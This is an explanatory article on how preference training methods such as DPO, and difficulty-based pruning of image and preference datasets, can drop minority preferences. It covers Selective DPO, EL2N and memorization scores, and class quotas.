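# When training ignores the examples a model gets wrong: whose preferences are lost

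## How preference training decides which examples count

Preference training is a late stage in making a language or image model. A developer first trains a large network to continue text or reproduce images, then adjusts it using people's judgments of its outputs. These judgments are usually comparisons, because people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason developers moved from written specifications to learned scores.

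People disagree in these comparisons. Some training methods remove the comparisons that are hard for a model to predict, or give them less weight. This can remove mistakes from the data, but it can also remove what a minority of people want. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of the standard methods, which already favour some comparisons over others and, under common settings, favour majorities.

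### From a choice to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two outputs, one of which a rater has marked as better. The rater may be a person or another AI model. Because the label only compares the two outputs, a model can learn from a pair even when both answers are wrong or both are right, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook. On a five-point scale a rater can call a tie, but an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so a rater who sees no difference must still pick a side. Developers then commonly reduce the eight points to "A" or "B", which records a strong preference and a forced choice in the same way.

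To learn from such marks, developers assume that each output has a hidden score, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two outputs' scores to calculate the probability that the first is preferred. It does this with the logistic function σ, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 gives about 0.88, and a lead of 5 gives more than 0.99. To supply the scores, developers train a network called a reward model on preference pairs. Training reduces a penalty called the loss, which for each pair is −log σ(m), where the margin m is the preferred output's score minus the rejected output's score. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of +2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2.

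One set of scores has to serve all raters. Halpern and colleagues write that this approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. They also show that when a prompt has many possible answers and people disagree about them, the scores in the ideal case rank each answer by how often it would be preferred to another answer drawn at random. This ranking favours answers that few people object to over answers that divide people.

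The language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual objective also penalizes it for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a number β. When β is small, the model can move a long way for a slightly higher score.

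In 2023 a shortcut appeared. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without the separate reward model. They started from the known solution of the objective above, in which the best possible model gives an answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀ is the reference model's probability, and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The term with Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one score from the other. The margin of a pair becomes

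m = β × [log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))]

and the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is once more −log σ(m). The language model's own probabilities now do the work of the scores. One consequence is easy to miss. A negative margin means that training has so far favoured the rejected answer more than the preferred one, relative to the reference model. The model may still give the preferred answer the higher probability outright.

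### Which pairs move the model most

How strongly a pair moves the model depends on how steeply its loss, −log σ(m), changes with the margin m. The logistic function σ(m) has slope σ(m) × (1 − σ(m)), so the slope of the loss is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). Each training step therefore raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one with a strength proportional to σ(−m). This weight is about 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at zero, and about 0.12 at +2. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by two points counts roughly seven times as much as one it ranks correctly by two points.

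At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and all pairs count equally. The weights spread out as training goes on, more slowly when β is small. At β = 0.01, the two log ratios must differ by 200 before the margin reaches 2.

Standard DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the model and the label disagree, regardless of why they disagree. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because the language model could degenerate when they trained without it.

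### Why a pair can have a high loss

Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story, and the model predicts that raters will prefer a gentle answer to a blunt one. A rater picks the blunt one. The loss is the same whatever the reason for that choice. The rater may have misclicked, picked at random because the two answers were so close, or been tired and clicked through without reading. The gentle answer may misdescribe the plot in a way that the rater noticed and the model is too weak to detect. Or the rater may like blunt criticism when most people do not.

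Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort disagreement between raters by its cause. Slips, inattention and unclear guidelines produce noise, which better instructions and shorter tasks can reduce. Disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experience is signal, which Kraus and Kroll want developers to keep. The mix of noise and signal depends on the task. Counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document has one right answer, while judging whether a text is sexist requires raters to draw on their own experience. The paper also describes a common practice of treating disagreement as a sign that an item is "hard" and excluding the item. This practice rests on the assumption that each item has a single true label.

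According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), independent errors that lean in no direction average out over many labels, while a systematic shift among raters can persist into the reward model and change how likely the trained model is to give particular answers. There is still good reason to clean the data, because random errors pull the recorded split toward even. If one label in ten is flipped by mistake, a true split of 70 to 30 is recorded as 66 to 34.

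Labeling mistakes are hard to find. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a model's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4 percent of the examples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6 percent in HelpSteer and 6.1 percent in UltraFeedback, but 39 percent in HH-RLHF and 48 percent in SHP. They treat these figures as estimates of noise, but the two largest are hard to accept as error rates. Raters who choose at random are wrong half the time, so a 48 percent error rate would mean that almost everyone who contributed to SHP chose at random. It seems more likely that the underlying model could not predict the flagged choices. Near ties, weak models and real differences of taste all make choices harder to predict.

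Difficulty depends partly on the model, so a pair that is hard for one model may be easy for another. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model with 14 billion parameters could make use of a larger share of hard pairs than one with 3 billion.

### Reweighting, filtering and ordering

Developers can reweight hard examples, filter them out or change the order of training. Reweighting multiplies σ(−m) by a further factor, so a label stays in the data but moves the model more or less than before. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for example, shrinks the weight of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Filtering removes single pairs or everything a particular rater produced. Ordering, which researchers call curriculum learning, keeps every example but presents the easy ones first.

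Filtering, weighting and ordering overlap. Giving an example a weight close to zero has almost the same effect as filtering it out. Training on examples from easy to hard and stopping before the end also filters out the hardest ones.

Pan and colleagues propose a filter that works during training. It leaves unmatched a share of the data equal to the estimated noise, which would be 39 percent on HH-RLHF. They tested it on other datasets, where they flipped known labels at chosen rates and left the test labels untouched. Because the filter had to find labels known to be wrong, good results there are weak evidence of how well it would work on a dataset in which an unknown part of the "noise" is opinion.

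Majority voting also removes labels. Halpern and colleagues observe that when several raters judge the same pair, many prominent projects keep only the majority label and treat the rest of the vote as noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead stores the share of raters on the winning side of each pair as a "soft label", though it discards exact ties.

### What it means to drop a preference

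A preference can be lost because its label no longer affects training, or in the sense that the people who hold it like the finished model less. Researchers can measure the second kind of loss only if they know who belongs to which group and report results for each. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) does this by reporting separate scores and win rates for a minority and a majority. A stricter test is whether the model ever still gives the answer the minority prefers, however many times it is sampled.

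These losses can occur separately. Removing one of fifty near-identical labels from a dataset will change nothing that a user could notice, and a model can stop giving an answer even though every label is still in the dataset.

A viewpoint can vanish before preference training begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training stages and measured how much its answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. In the version that reasons at length, fine-tuning on example answers removed 62 percent of the original variety, and preference training with DPO removed a further 4 percent. In the version for ordinary instructions, the figures were 38 and 23 percent. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, and the measure does not show whose views disappeared. Still, a researcher who finds a viewpoint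 missing from a finished model cannot assume that the preference data caused the loss.

### A pair that splits people 70 to 30

Take a prompt with two answers, A and B, where 70 percent of people prefer A and 30 percent prefer B. Nobody slips, nobody is careless, and the data contain many labels for this pair. Let m now stand for the score of A minus the score of B. Each A label pushes m up with weight σ(−m), and each B label pushes it down with weight σ(m). The scores settle where the two forces balance:

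0.7 × σ(−m) = 0.3 × σ(m)

The solution is σ(m) = 0.7, or m = log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, so the log loss recovers the true split. It does this by giving extra weight to wrongly ranked pairs. At the balance point, each B label has a weight of 0.7 and each A label has a weight of 0.3, which is just enough for the smaller group's labels to balance the larger group's. A method that reduces the weight of wrongly ranked pairs reduces the weight of B labels most, which moves the balance point towards A.

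The problem arises when training turns scores into behaviour. The formula for the best possible model divides the score by β inside an exponential, so the odds of A against B are the reference model's odds multiplied by (0.7/0.3) to the power 1/β. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general form of this result for both reward-model training and DPO, and give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β. The table gives the odds for a reference model that is equally likely to produce A or B. The last column gives the odds if a filter also removes half of the B labels, leaving 70 labels for A and 15 for B.

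| β | Odds of A to B, all labels kept | Share of answers that are B | Odds of A to B, half of the B labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 (70 to 30) | 30% | 4.7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 16% | 22 to 1 |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 0.02% | about 4.9 million to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 6 × 10³⁶ to 1 | practically none | about 8 × 10⁶⁶ to 1 |

At β = 0.1, then, the answer that three in ten people prefer has nearly disappeared, even though nobody filtered the data. Majority voting increases the imbalance. If three raters judge each copy of the pair and only the majority label is kept, a 70 to 30 split becomes roughly 78 to 22, and the odds at β = 0.1 rise from 4,800 to 1 to about 400,000 to 1.

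In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues used the term "preference collapse" for the extreme outcome in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. They stress that it can occur even with a perfect reward model, and they attribute much of the problem to the reference model. At β = 1, a reference model that favours B by nine to one leaves A with only about 21 percent of the answers, even though 70 percent of preferences favour A. Such lopsided reference models seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's preference between them was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect this is because the answers differ in length, since a longer answer's probability is the product of more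 token probabilities.

Rafailov and colleagues credit the KL penalty with keeping answers varied, whereas Slocum and colleagues say it causes the loss of variety. The formula partly supports both views. Without the penalty, the model would always give the answer that a 51 percent majority prefers, so the penalty does protect the minority. But at the values of β that developers normally choose, it protects a 30 percent minority very little.

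The calculation describes an optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. Xiao and colleagues add that learned reward models often overfit their data, in which case β can act as a correction to the scores and its distorting effect is relatively minor. The minority is also at a disadvantage because many datasets contain just one label per pair, which looks the same as a unanimous vote. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) explains that under the Bradley–Terry model, a unanimous preference implies an infinite gap between the scores, so the rejected answer should have zero probability at any β. The model can recover the figure of 0.70 only if it pools what it learns from many similar pairs.

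A faithful 70 to 30 split is not always desirable either. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes, which nobody wants a model to repeat in half of its answers. Collapse is harmful when the 30 percent were neither mistaken nor careless, but Slocum and colleagues concede that some favouring of the majority helps when the variation is mere error, as a vote cancels out individual mistakes. They cite a 37 percent rate of disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF, much of which researchers attribute to random noise.

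Experiments that remove hard examples or reduce their weight should be compared with ordinary training at the same β, because a one-sided model is weak evidence against a filter if the unfiltered model is just as one-sided. At β = 0.1, the filter in the table reduces B from one answer in 4,800 to one in 4.9 million, a difference that no realistic number of samples would show. The filter's effect is much easier to see in the estimated preference, which moves from 0.70 to 0.82.

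## Removing examples from image datasets by difficulty

Much of the research on ranking training examples by difficulty comes from image classification, in which a model names what a photograph shows. The usual aim is to save computing time, since large datasets contain many similar pictures and a model may learn as much from half of them. To prune a dataset, a researcher trains a preliminary model, uses it to score every image, removes the images at one end of the ranking and trains a new model on the rest.

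Many of these methods remove the easy images and keep the hard ones, whereas developers who prune preference pairs often do the reverse. Most of the experiments use the same few datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet has more than 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

### Two difficulty scores

The EL2N score (for "error L2-norm") measures how wrong a model is about an image early in training. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite introduced it in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021). They trained about ten networks from different random starting points, for only about ten passes through the data. Each network gives an image a probability for every class. The error for each class is this probability minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for all others. The score is the square root of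 the sum of the squared errors, averaged over the networks.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and an image has the label "cat". A network that gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 makes errors of −0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, which have a length of 0.12. If the probabilities are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the length is 1.24, close to the maximum of 1.41. The score is the same whether the image shows an unusual cat or a dog that somebody labeled wrongly.

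Paul and colleagues kept the images with high scores and could remove half of CIFAR-10 and a quarter of CIFAR-100 without losing test accuracy. They also found that removing a small group of images with the highest scores improved accuracy, and that this helped more when some labels were corrupted.

A memorization score measures how far a model depends on having seen one particular image. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it for whole datasets. It is the difference between two probabilities:

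memorization = P(correct on the image after training with it) − P(correct after training without it)

A typical photograph of a bee scores near 0, because the model can learn to recognise it from the other bee photographs in the dataset. A score near 1 means that the model gets the label right only if it was trained on that image. Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs, since it requires leaving out each image in turn and retraining several times. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70 percent of the images. For each image, about 2,800 of the models had seen it and about 1,200 had not. They estimated the score as the difference in accuracy on that image between the two groups.

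### Why rare examples look like mistakes

Feldman and Zhang wanted to test an explanation of why networks memorize, which starts from the idea that a dataset is a mixture of many subgroups, a large share of them rare. If the training data contain only one picture from a rare subgroup, a model can learn that subgroup only by memorizing the picture. But nothing in the rest of the data distinguishes that picture from a mislabeled one, which is just as unlike its neighbours. A model therefore has to memorize some errors too if it is to do well on rare subgroups.

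About 32 percent of ImageNet's images had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang looked at images with high scores and found a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled ones.

They then searched CIFAR-100 for training images that each strongly affected whether the model correctly classified a test image of the same class. They found 1,015 pairs of training and test images, involving 888 test images, of which 774 depended strongly on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2 percent of the dataset, lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72 to 45 percent. Accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Part of the effect comes from how people collected the data, because the strongest pairs were nearly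 all near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80 percent of the pairs were weaker, and most of these were unrelated photographs of similar-looking things.

Feldman and Zhang conclude that techniques which limit memorization will disproportionately harm under-represented subgroups. Their experiments concern kinds of images, not groups of people, but the reasoning applies to any filter that removes hard examples, because it can delete the only examples of a subgroup along with the mistakes.

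### Keeping hard examples when data are plentiful

Whether hard examples are worth keeping depends on how much data there is. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analysed a simple model that learns a straight boundary between two classes of points, where hard points are those close to the true boundary. With little data, the model does better when trained on easy points, which show roughly where the boundary runs. With plenty of data, it soon has that rough position, and hard points become more useful because they show exactly where the boundary is. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained a network on CIFAR-10 pruned with EL2N.

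The ranking must also be accurate. In the theory, if the preliminary model's boundary is 20 degrees off the true one, pruning the dataset to less than 46 percent of its original size brings no further gain, however large the dataset is.

A network trained on all of the ImageNet training images had the right class among its top five predictions 90.8 percent of the time. This figure was 90.7 percent for training on the 80 percent of images with the highest memorization scores, and 89.9 percent for training on a random 80 percent.

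### What pruning does to the weakest classes

An average over 1,000 classes can hide the loss of a few classes. Sorscher and colleagues found that pruning by any of their scores made class sizes more unequal, because some classes are almost all easy images and others almost all hard ones. In their main ImageNet experiments, they therefore kept at least half as many images in each class as equal pruning would have kept.

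They also compared the per-class accuracy of a network trained on all of ImageNet with that of networks trained on 80 percent subsets chosen by three different scores. Accuracy barely changed for most classes and fell very slightly for those the full-data network already predicted worst. This is reassuring about mild pruning with a guaranteed minimum, but it is weak evidence about the effects of removing half of the data or more.

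*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) reports more damage from heavier pruning. One of the tested methods, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images on which a model's confidence varies most during training. On CIFAR-100, it had arguably the best average accuracy of all the methods but very poor accuracy in the worst class. It pruned difficult classes the most, and had removed entire classes by the time a tenth of the dataset remained. This is probably because confidence stays steadily low on images the model never learns, so they appear uninformative. EL2N did less harm, and several methods slightly improved accuracy in the worst class.

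Vysogorets and colleagues propose setting a quota for each class and choosing images at random within it. The share of class k that stays in the dataset is

d_k = d × (1 − r_k) / Z

Here d is the share of the whole dataset to keep, r_k is a preliminary model's accuracy on class k, and Z is the average error over the dataset. Suppose two classes of equal size have accuracies of 90 and 60 percent, and half of the data is to be removed. Z is then 0.25, so the first class keeps 20 percent of its images and the second keeps 80 percent. Removing half of CIFAR-100 this way raised worst-class accuracy to 45.4 percent, from 35.8 percent with the full dataset, but lowered average accuracy by just under 6 points. Training on all the data with extra weight on classes with high error raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points.

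This works partly because examples are removed at random within each class. Vysogorets and colleagues give a simplified example with two equally common classes, one compact and one spread out. The boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8 percent of the compact class and 12.1 percent of the spread-out one. Removing the most typical points takes more from the compact class but leaves the boundary almost where it was, because the points near it remain. Removing points from the compact class at random moves the boundary until both classes have an error of 9.1 percent. This helps the spread-out class but hurts the compact one, and the average error rises from about 8.5 to 9.1 percent.

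The same approach can protect groups within a class. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against forest, so models learn to classify birds by the background and fail on the exceptions. Quotas for each combination of bird and background raised accuracy in the worst group, but researchers can set them only if every image has a group label.

More recent comparisons show how much the result depends on the dataset. *RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) compared its own method with seven earlier ones on six datasets. The table gives average accuracy and accuracy in the worst class for four of the methods. iNaturalist has more than 600,000 photographs of living things in 13 classes, which range in size from 381 to 196,613 images.

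| Method | ImageNet, half kept: average | ImageNet: worst class | iNaturalist, a tenth kept: average | iNaturalist: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 84.5% | 20.7% | 83.6% | 69.7% |
| Fixed subset, scored over a whole training run (TDDS) | 78.8% | 0% | 63.2% | 0% |
| Class quotas of Vysogorets and colleagues | 71.8% | 0% | 78.3% | 65.1% |
| New random subset for each pass (RS2) | 84.3% | 19.3% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
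| RCAP | 84.4% | 24.0% | 83.0% | 68.5% |

The quotas worked well on iNaturalist, but on ImageNet they left the model with zero accuracy on at least one class. Vysogorets and colleagues had found that their quotas improved the worst class on ImageNet. The difference may be due to training, since Vysogorets and colleagues trained a whole network from scratch, while Hassan and colleagues trained a small network on top of an existing image model. Accuracy on the worst of 1,000 classes is also noisy because each class has only 50 test images.

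Drawing a new random half of the images before each pass did almost no harm on ImageNet, probably because no image was permanently removed. This approach failed on iNaturalist, where a random tenth contains only about 38 images of the smallest class. RCAP also draws a new subset for each pass, but it takes more images from classes with a high total loss and favours hard images within each class. It caps the loss it uses for selection to avoid repeatedly choosing mislabeled or damaged images.

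The preliminary model can itself introduce bias. In *UNSEEN* (2025), differences in accuracy between classes grew rapidly with heavier pruning when the scoring models had trained on the images they scored, but stayed smaller when they had not. This fits the memorization argument, since a model that has memorized a rare image predicts it well, so the image looks easy and therefore dispensable.

### Wrong labels reverse the rule

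Keeping hard images makes sense only if most of their labels are right. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, gave a random wrong label to 30 percent of the examples in three datasets, two of images and one of computer-generated points. Keeping the examples with high EL2N scores failed completely, because the mislabeled ones tended to have the highest scores and stayed in the data longest. Removing the hardest examples first worked much better. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it did about as well as a filter given a list of the mislabeled examples.

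This supports dropping preference pairs that are hard because of mistakes. Freese and Theunissen caution that pruning may look better on data with artificial errors than it would on real data, which have more kinds of problems. They also found that when the labels were clean and nearly all of the data were removed, keeping a random selection worked better than keeping either the hardest or the easiest examples.

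### Quality filters for text

Developers of language models often filter web text by its resemblance to chosen sources instead of by difficulty, and this can favour some writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, a classifier that separates Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from random web text. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest (one percentage point for a doubling of home values), and all the factors together explained 14 percent of the variation between schools. News sites with a poor record on facts scored as well as reliable ones. The study did not measure whether students wrote in dialect, but one of the 30 dataset builders whom Zhao, Scheuerman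 and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* described quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular.

### From image classes to preferences

A photograph of a black swan shows a swan even if such photographs are rare, so a researcher can test a pruned model against the right answer and notice that it no longer recognises a class. A contested preference has no such right answer. In the earlier example, people split 70 to 30 between A and B. A model that has learned this split and a model that has never seen a B label both predict A, and both match 70 percent of new labels. A researcher therefore can't detect the missing B labels from accuracy, but can from log loss, which depends on the predicted probability.

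For a preference pair, the EL2N formula reduces to √2 × σ(−m), which is proportional to the pair's weight in DPO. Once a model has learned the 70 to 30 split, each A label scores 0.42 and each B label scores 0.99. Removing the highest-scoring examples, as one would to remove errors, removes the B labels first. The usual practice with images is to remove the lowest-scoring examples, which would remove the A labels first and exaggerate the minority's share. Only random removal keeps the split the same on average.

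Quotas are harder to set for preferences than for image classes. A label favoring response B does not show whether the rater made a mistake or prefers B, and the same person may be in the minority on one prompt and in the majority on the next. A preference that appears in only one or two pairs, like a single photograph of a rare subgroup, cannot be distinguished from a mistake using the rest of the data. Asking the same rater again might show which it is, since people seldom make the same mistake twice.

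## Selective DPO: training only on the easier half of the preference pairs

Selective DPO prunes the hard preference pairs from a dataset and trains a model on the easy ones. Gao and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and reported that language models improved more when trained on the easier half of a dataset than on all of it. The method builds on curriculum learning, the practice of training on easy examples first.

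### Easy examples first

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues named curriculum learning in 2009. A curriculum needs a difficulty score for each example and a schedule for adding the harder ones.

In self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller proposed in 2010, the model's current loss takes the place of a fixed score. Apart from a term that keeps the model's weights small, training minimizes

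Σ vᵢ Lᵢ(w) − λ Σ vᵢ

Here w is the model's weights, Lᵢ(w) is the loss on example i, and vᵢ is 1 if the example counts and 0 if it does not. Counting an example adds Lᵢ(w) − λ to the total being minimized, so only examples with a loss below λ count. With λ = 1 and the DPO loss, a pair with a margin of +2 (loss 0.13) would count, but one with a margin of −2 (loss 2.13) would not. Kumar and colleagues raise λ in steps until every example counts. If a developer stops before then, the model's early rankings determine which labels it can still learn from.

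In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers with the easy images first, the hard images first or a random order. With the usual training time and clean labels, no order was significantly better than ordinary training. Easy-first training helped when they cut training to a twentieth of its usual length or less, or when they added wrong labels. Preference training resembles both cases, since developers often go through the data only once and the labels are noisy.

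### How Selective DPO chooses pairs

Gao and colleagues first checked whether some preference pairs are consistently harder than others. They trained four language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each on ten different subsets of the data. For each of 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which its margin stayed above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in a similar order across all 40 runs.

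This consistency shows that a pair's difficulty is not due to chance in one training run. It does not show why the pair is difficult, because models could learn labeling mistakes and sincere minority views equally late in every run.

Tracking every pair at every step is expensive, so the method uses a cheaper score:

1. Split the dataset randomly into two halves and train a scoring model on each half with DPO.
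2. Repeat this with two more random splits, which gives six scoring models. (Gao and colleagues call them reference models, but they are separate from the reference model in the DPO loss.)
3. Calculate each pair's loss under the three scoring models that did not train on it, and take the average. This is the validation loss.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest validation loss and train a new model on them with DPO, from easy to hard.

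A pair's validation loss had a correlation of about 0.93 with the step at which models learned the pair. Models score only pairs they haven't trained on, so a pair can't appear easy just because a model memorized it.

For their main experiments, Gao and colleagues kept 50 percent of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs. That is a severe cut if the aim is to remove errors, because Cleanlab, the program Pan and colleagues used to look for wrong labels, flagged only 6.1 percent of the pairs.

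### Gains and losses

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo. Such judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the benchmark also includes a length-corrected win rate. Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder prompts, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems. The table compares ordinary DPO on all of UltraFeedback with Selective DPO on half of it.

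| Test | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 30.4% | 14.5% | 54.8% | 48.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 9 to 16 percent is measured in percentage points of win rate, before correcting for answer length. The correction reduces the gain to between 7 and 12 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. They also chose to keep 50 percent of the pairs after an earlier experiment that used the same 805 instructions with a different judge. Reusing the instructions probably inflates the result a little.

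Most of Selective DPO's gain came from leaving out the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues compared training on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easy pairs in random order. In the sorted runs, performance rose during the easy part and fell once training reached the hard pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference.

Mistral-7B solved about half as many GSM8K problems after Selective DPO as after ordinary DPO, even though its win rate did not fall. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. The filter removed many pairs about mathematics because these are often hard, and the automatic scoring often rejected correct answers that the model gave in a conversational style. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50 brought the score back to 28.6 percent. The researchers could see this loss because mathematics has its own benchmark with known answers.

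### Why the removed pairs were hard

Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs exceed a model's capacity and are not necessarily mislabeled. To test for mislabeling, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40 percent of pairs in Argilla-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached these pairs.

This test is evidence only against the idea that *most* of the hard pairs are mislabeled. If a quarter of them had wrong labels, reversing every label would leave three quarters wrong, and training on them would still do harm. Gao and colleagues also tried reversing only the labels that a separate reward model, ArmoRM, flagged as wrong. On UltraFeedback, this raised the win rate of ordinary DPO by less than one point, which is better evidence against mislabeling as the main cause, provided that ArmoRM can detect the errors.

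The evidence that some pairs are hard because a model is too small comes from three sizes of Qwen-2.5 trained on Argilla-7k. Performance peaked when the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest 64 percent of the pairs, the 7-billion model on 71 percent and the 14-billion model on 81 percent. A larger model is no better at predicting a misclick, or an unusual taste that the prompt doesn't reveal, so the rise suggests that about a sixth of the dataset was hard because the smallest model was too weak. The rise doesn't explain why the hardest fifth didn't help even the 14-billion model. The best share for today's much larger models is unknown.

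The paper prints three pairs from each of three levels of difficulty. In the easiest pairs, a plain answer is preferred to one full of giggles and bouncing. The medium-difficulty pairs are labelled correctly and include a long addition and a translation from Japanese into Filipino. In the hardest pairs, a rambling answer is often labelled as better than a short one. One prompt asks whether a sentence about World Cup tickets follows from a text. The rejected answer is "Yes", and the preferred one gushes about how much fun the World Cup will be.

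Gao and colleagues regard some of the hardest pairs as mislabeled. They are probably right in this case, but a sincere preference for chatty answers would have produced an equally high loss.

### AI raters and AI judges

None of this shows what Selective DPO does to people's preferences, because people did not label the pairs. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected about 64,000 prompts and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In each pair made from these scores, the preferred answer is the one GPT-4 rated higher. Language models also rated the answers in Argilla-7k, according to *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

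Cui and colleagues write that preference data on a large enough scale "reflects the intrinsic values of the annotators". In UltraFeedback, the only annotator is GPT-4, which follows written grading criteria. Its choices often differ from people's. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained only on UltraFeedback predicted 65 to 68 percent of the choices in four datasets of human preferences. Some of the wrong predictions must be due to noise in the human labels.

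GPT-4's labels also often conflict with those of other AI systems. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the pairs in several popular datasets with an independent reward model. Its scores matched only 70 to 80 percent of the labels in UltraFeedback and three other datasets. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some labels may be arbitrary because the two answers are nearly identical.

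A hard pair in UltraFeedback may reflect an inconsistent score, a near tie or a difference too subtle for the model. It can't reflect the preferences of a minority of human raters, because no humans rated the pairs. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about whether Selective DPO harms such a minority.

The evaluation has the same limitation. ArmoRM judged the answers in the experiments on ordering and model size, and GPT-4 models judged those in the benchmarks. Each judge gives one verdict per comparison, so if 30 percent of users disliked the new answers, the win rate would fall only where the judge's verdicts matched their preferences.

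### The same filter on human labels

We can still work out how the filter would tend to affect human labels. Suppose each prompt has one label from a randomly chosen person. People would split 95 to 5 on half of the prompts and 70 to 30 on the other half. Nobody makes mistakes, and the scoring models have learned both splits exactly. The loss on a label is then the negative logarithm of the share of people who agree with it.

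| Label | Share of dataset | Validation loss | Kept if 50% of pairs stay | Kept if 81% of pairs stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 95–5 prompts | 47.5% | 0.05 | all | all |
| Majority, 70–30 prompts | 35% | 0.36 | 7% | 96% |
| Minority, 70–30 prompts | 15% | 1.20 | none | none |
| Minority, 95–5 prompts | 2.5% | 3.00 | none | none |

The filter removes every minority label even when it keeps 81 percent of the pairs, the share that suited the 14-billion-parameter model, so the remaining labels make people look unanimous on every prompt. When it keeps only half of the pairs, it also removes most of the evidence about contested prompts, and the model learns mainly from questions on which nearly everyone agrees.

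Real scoring models estimate these splits imperfectly, so some minority labels would remain in the training data. A minority preference can even be easy to predict if the prompt contains a clue to it, such as Filipino text or a mention of a religious belief, and the dataset has enough similar cases. The filter is most likely to remove minority labels from people whose prompts look like everyone else's.

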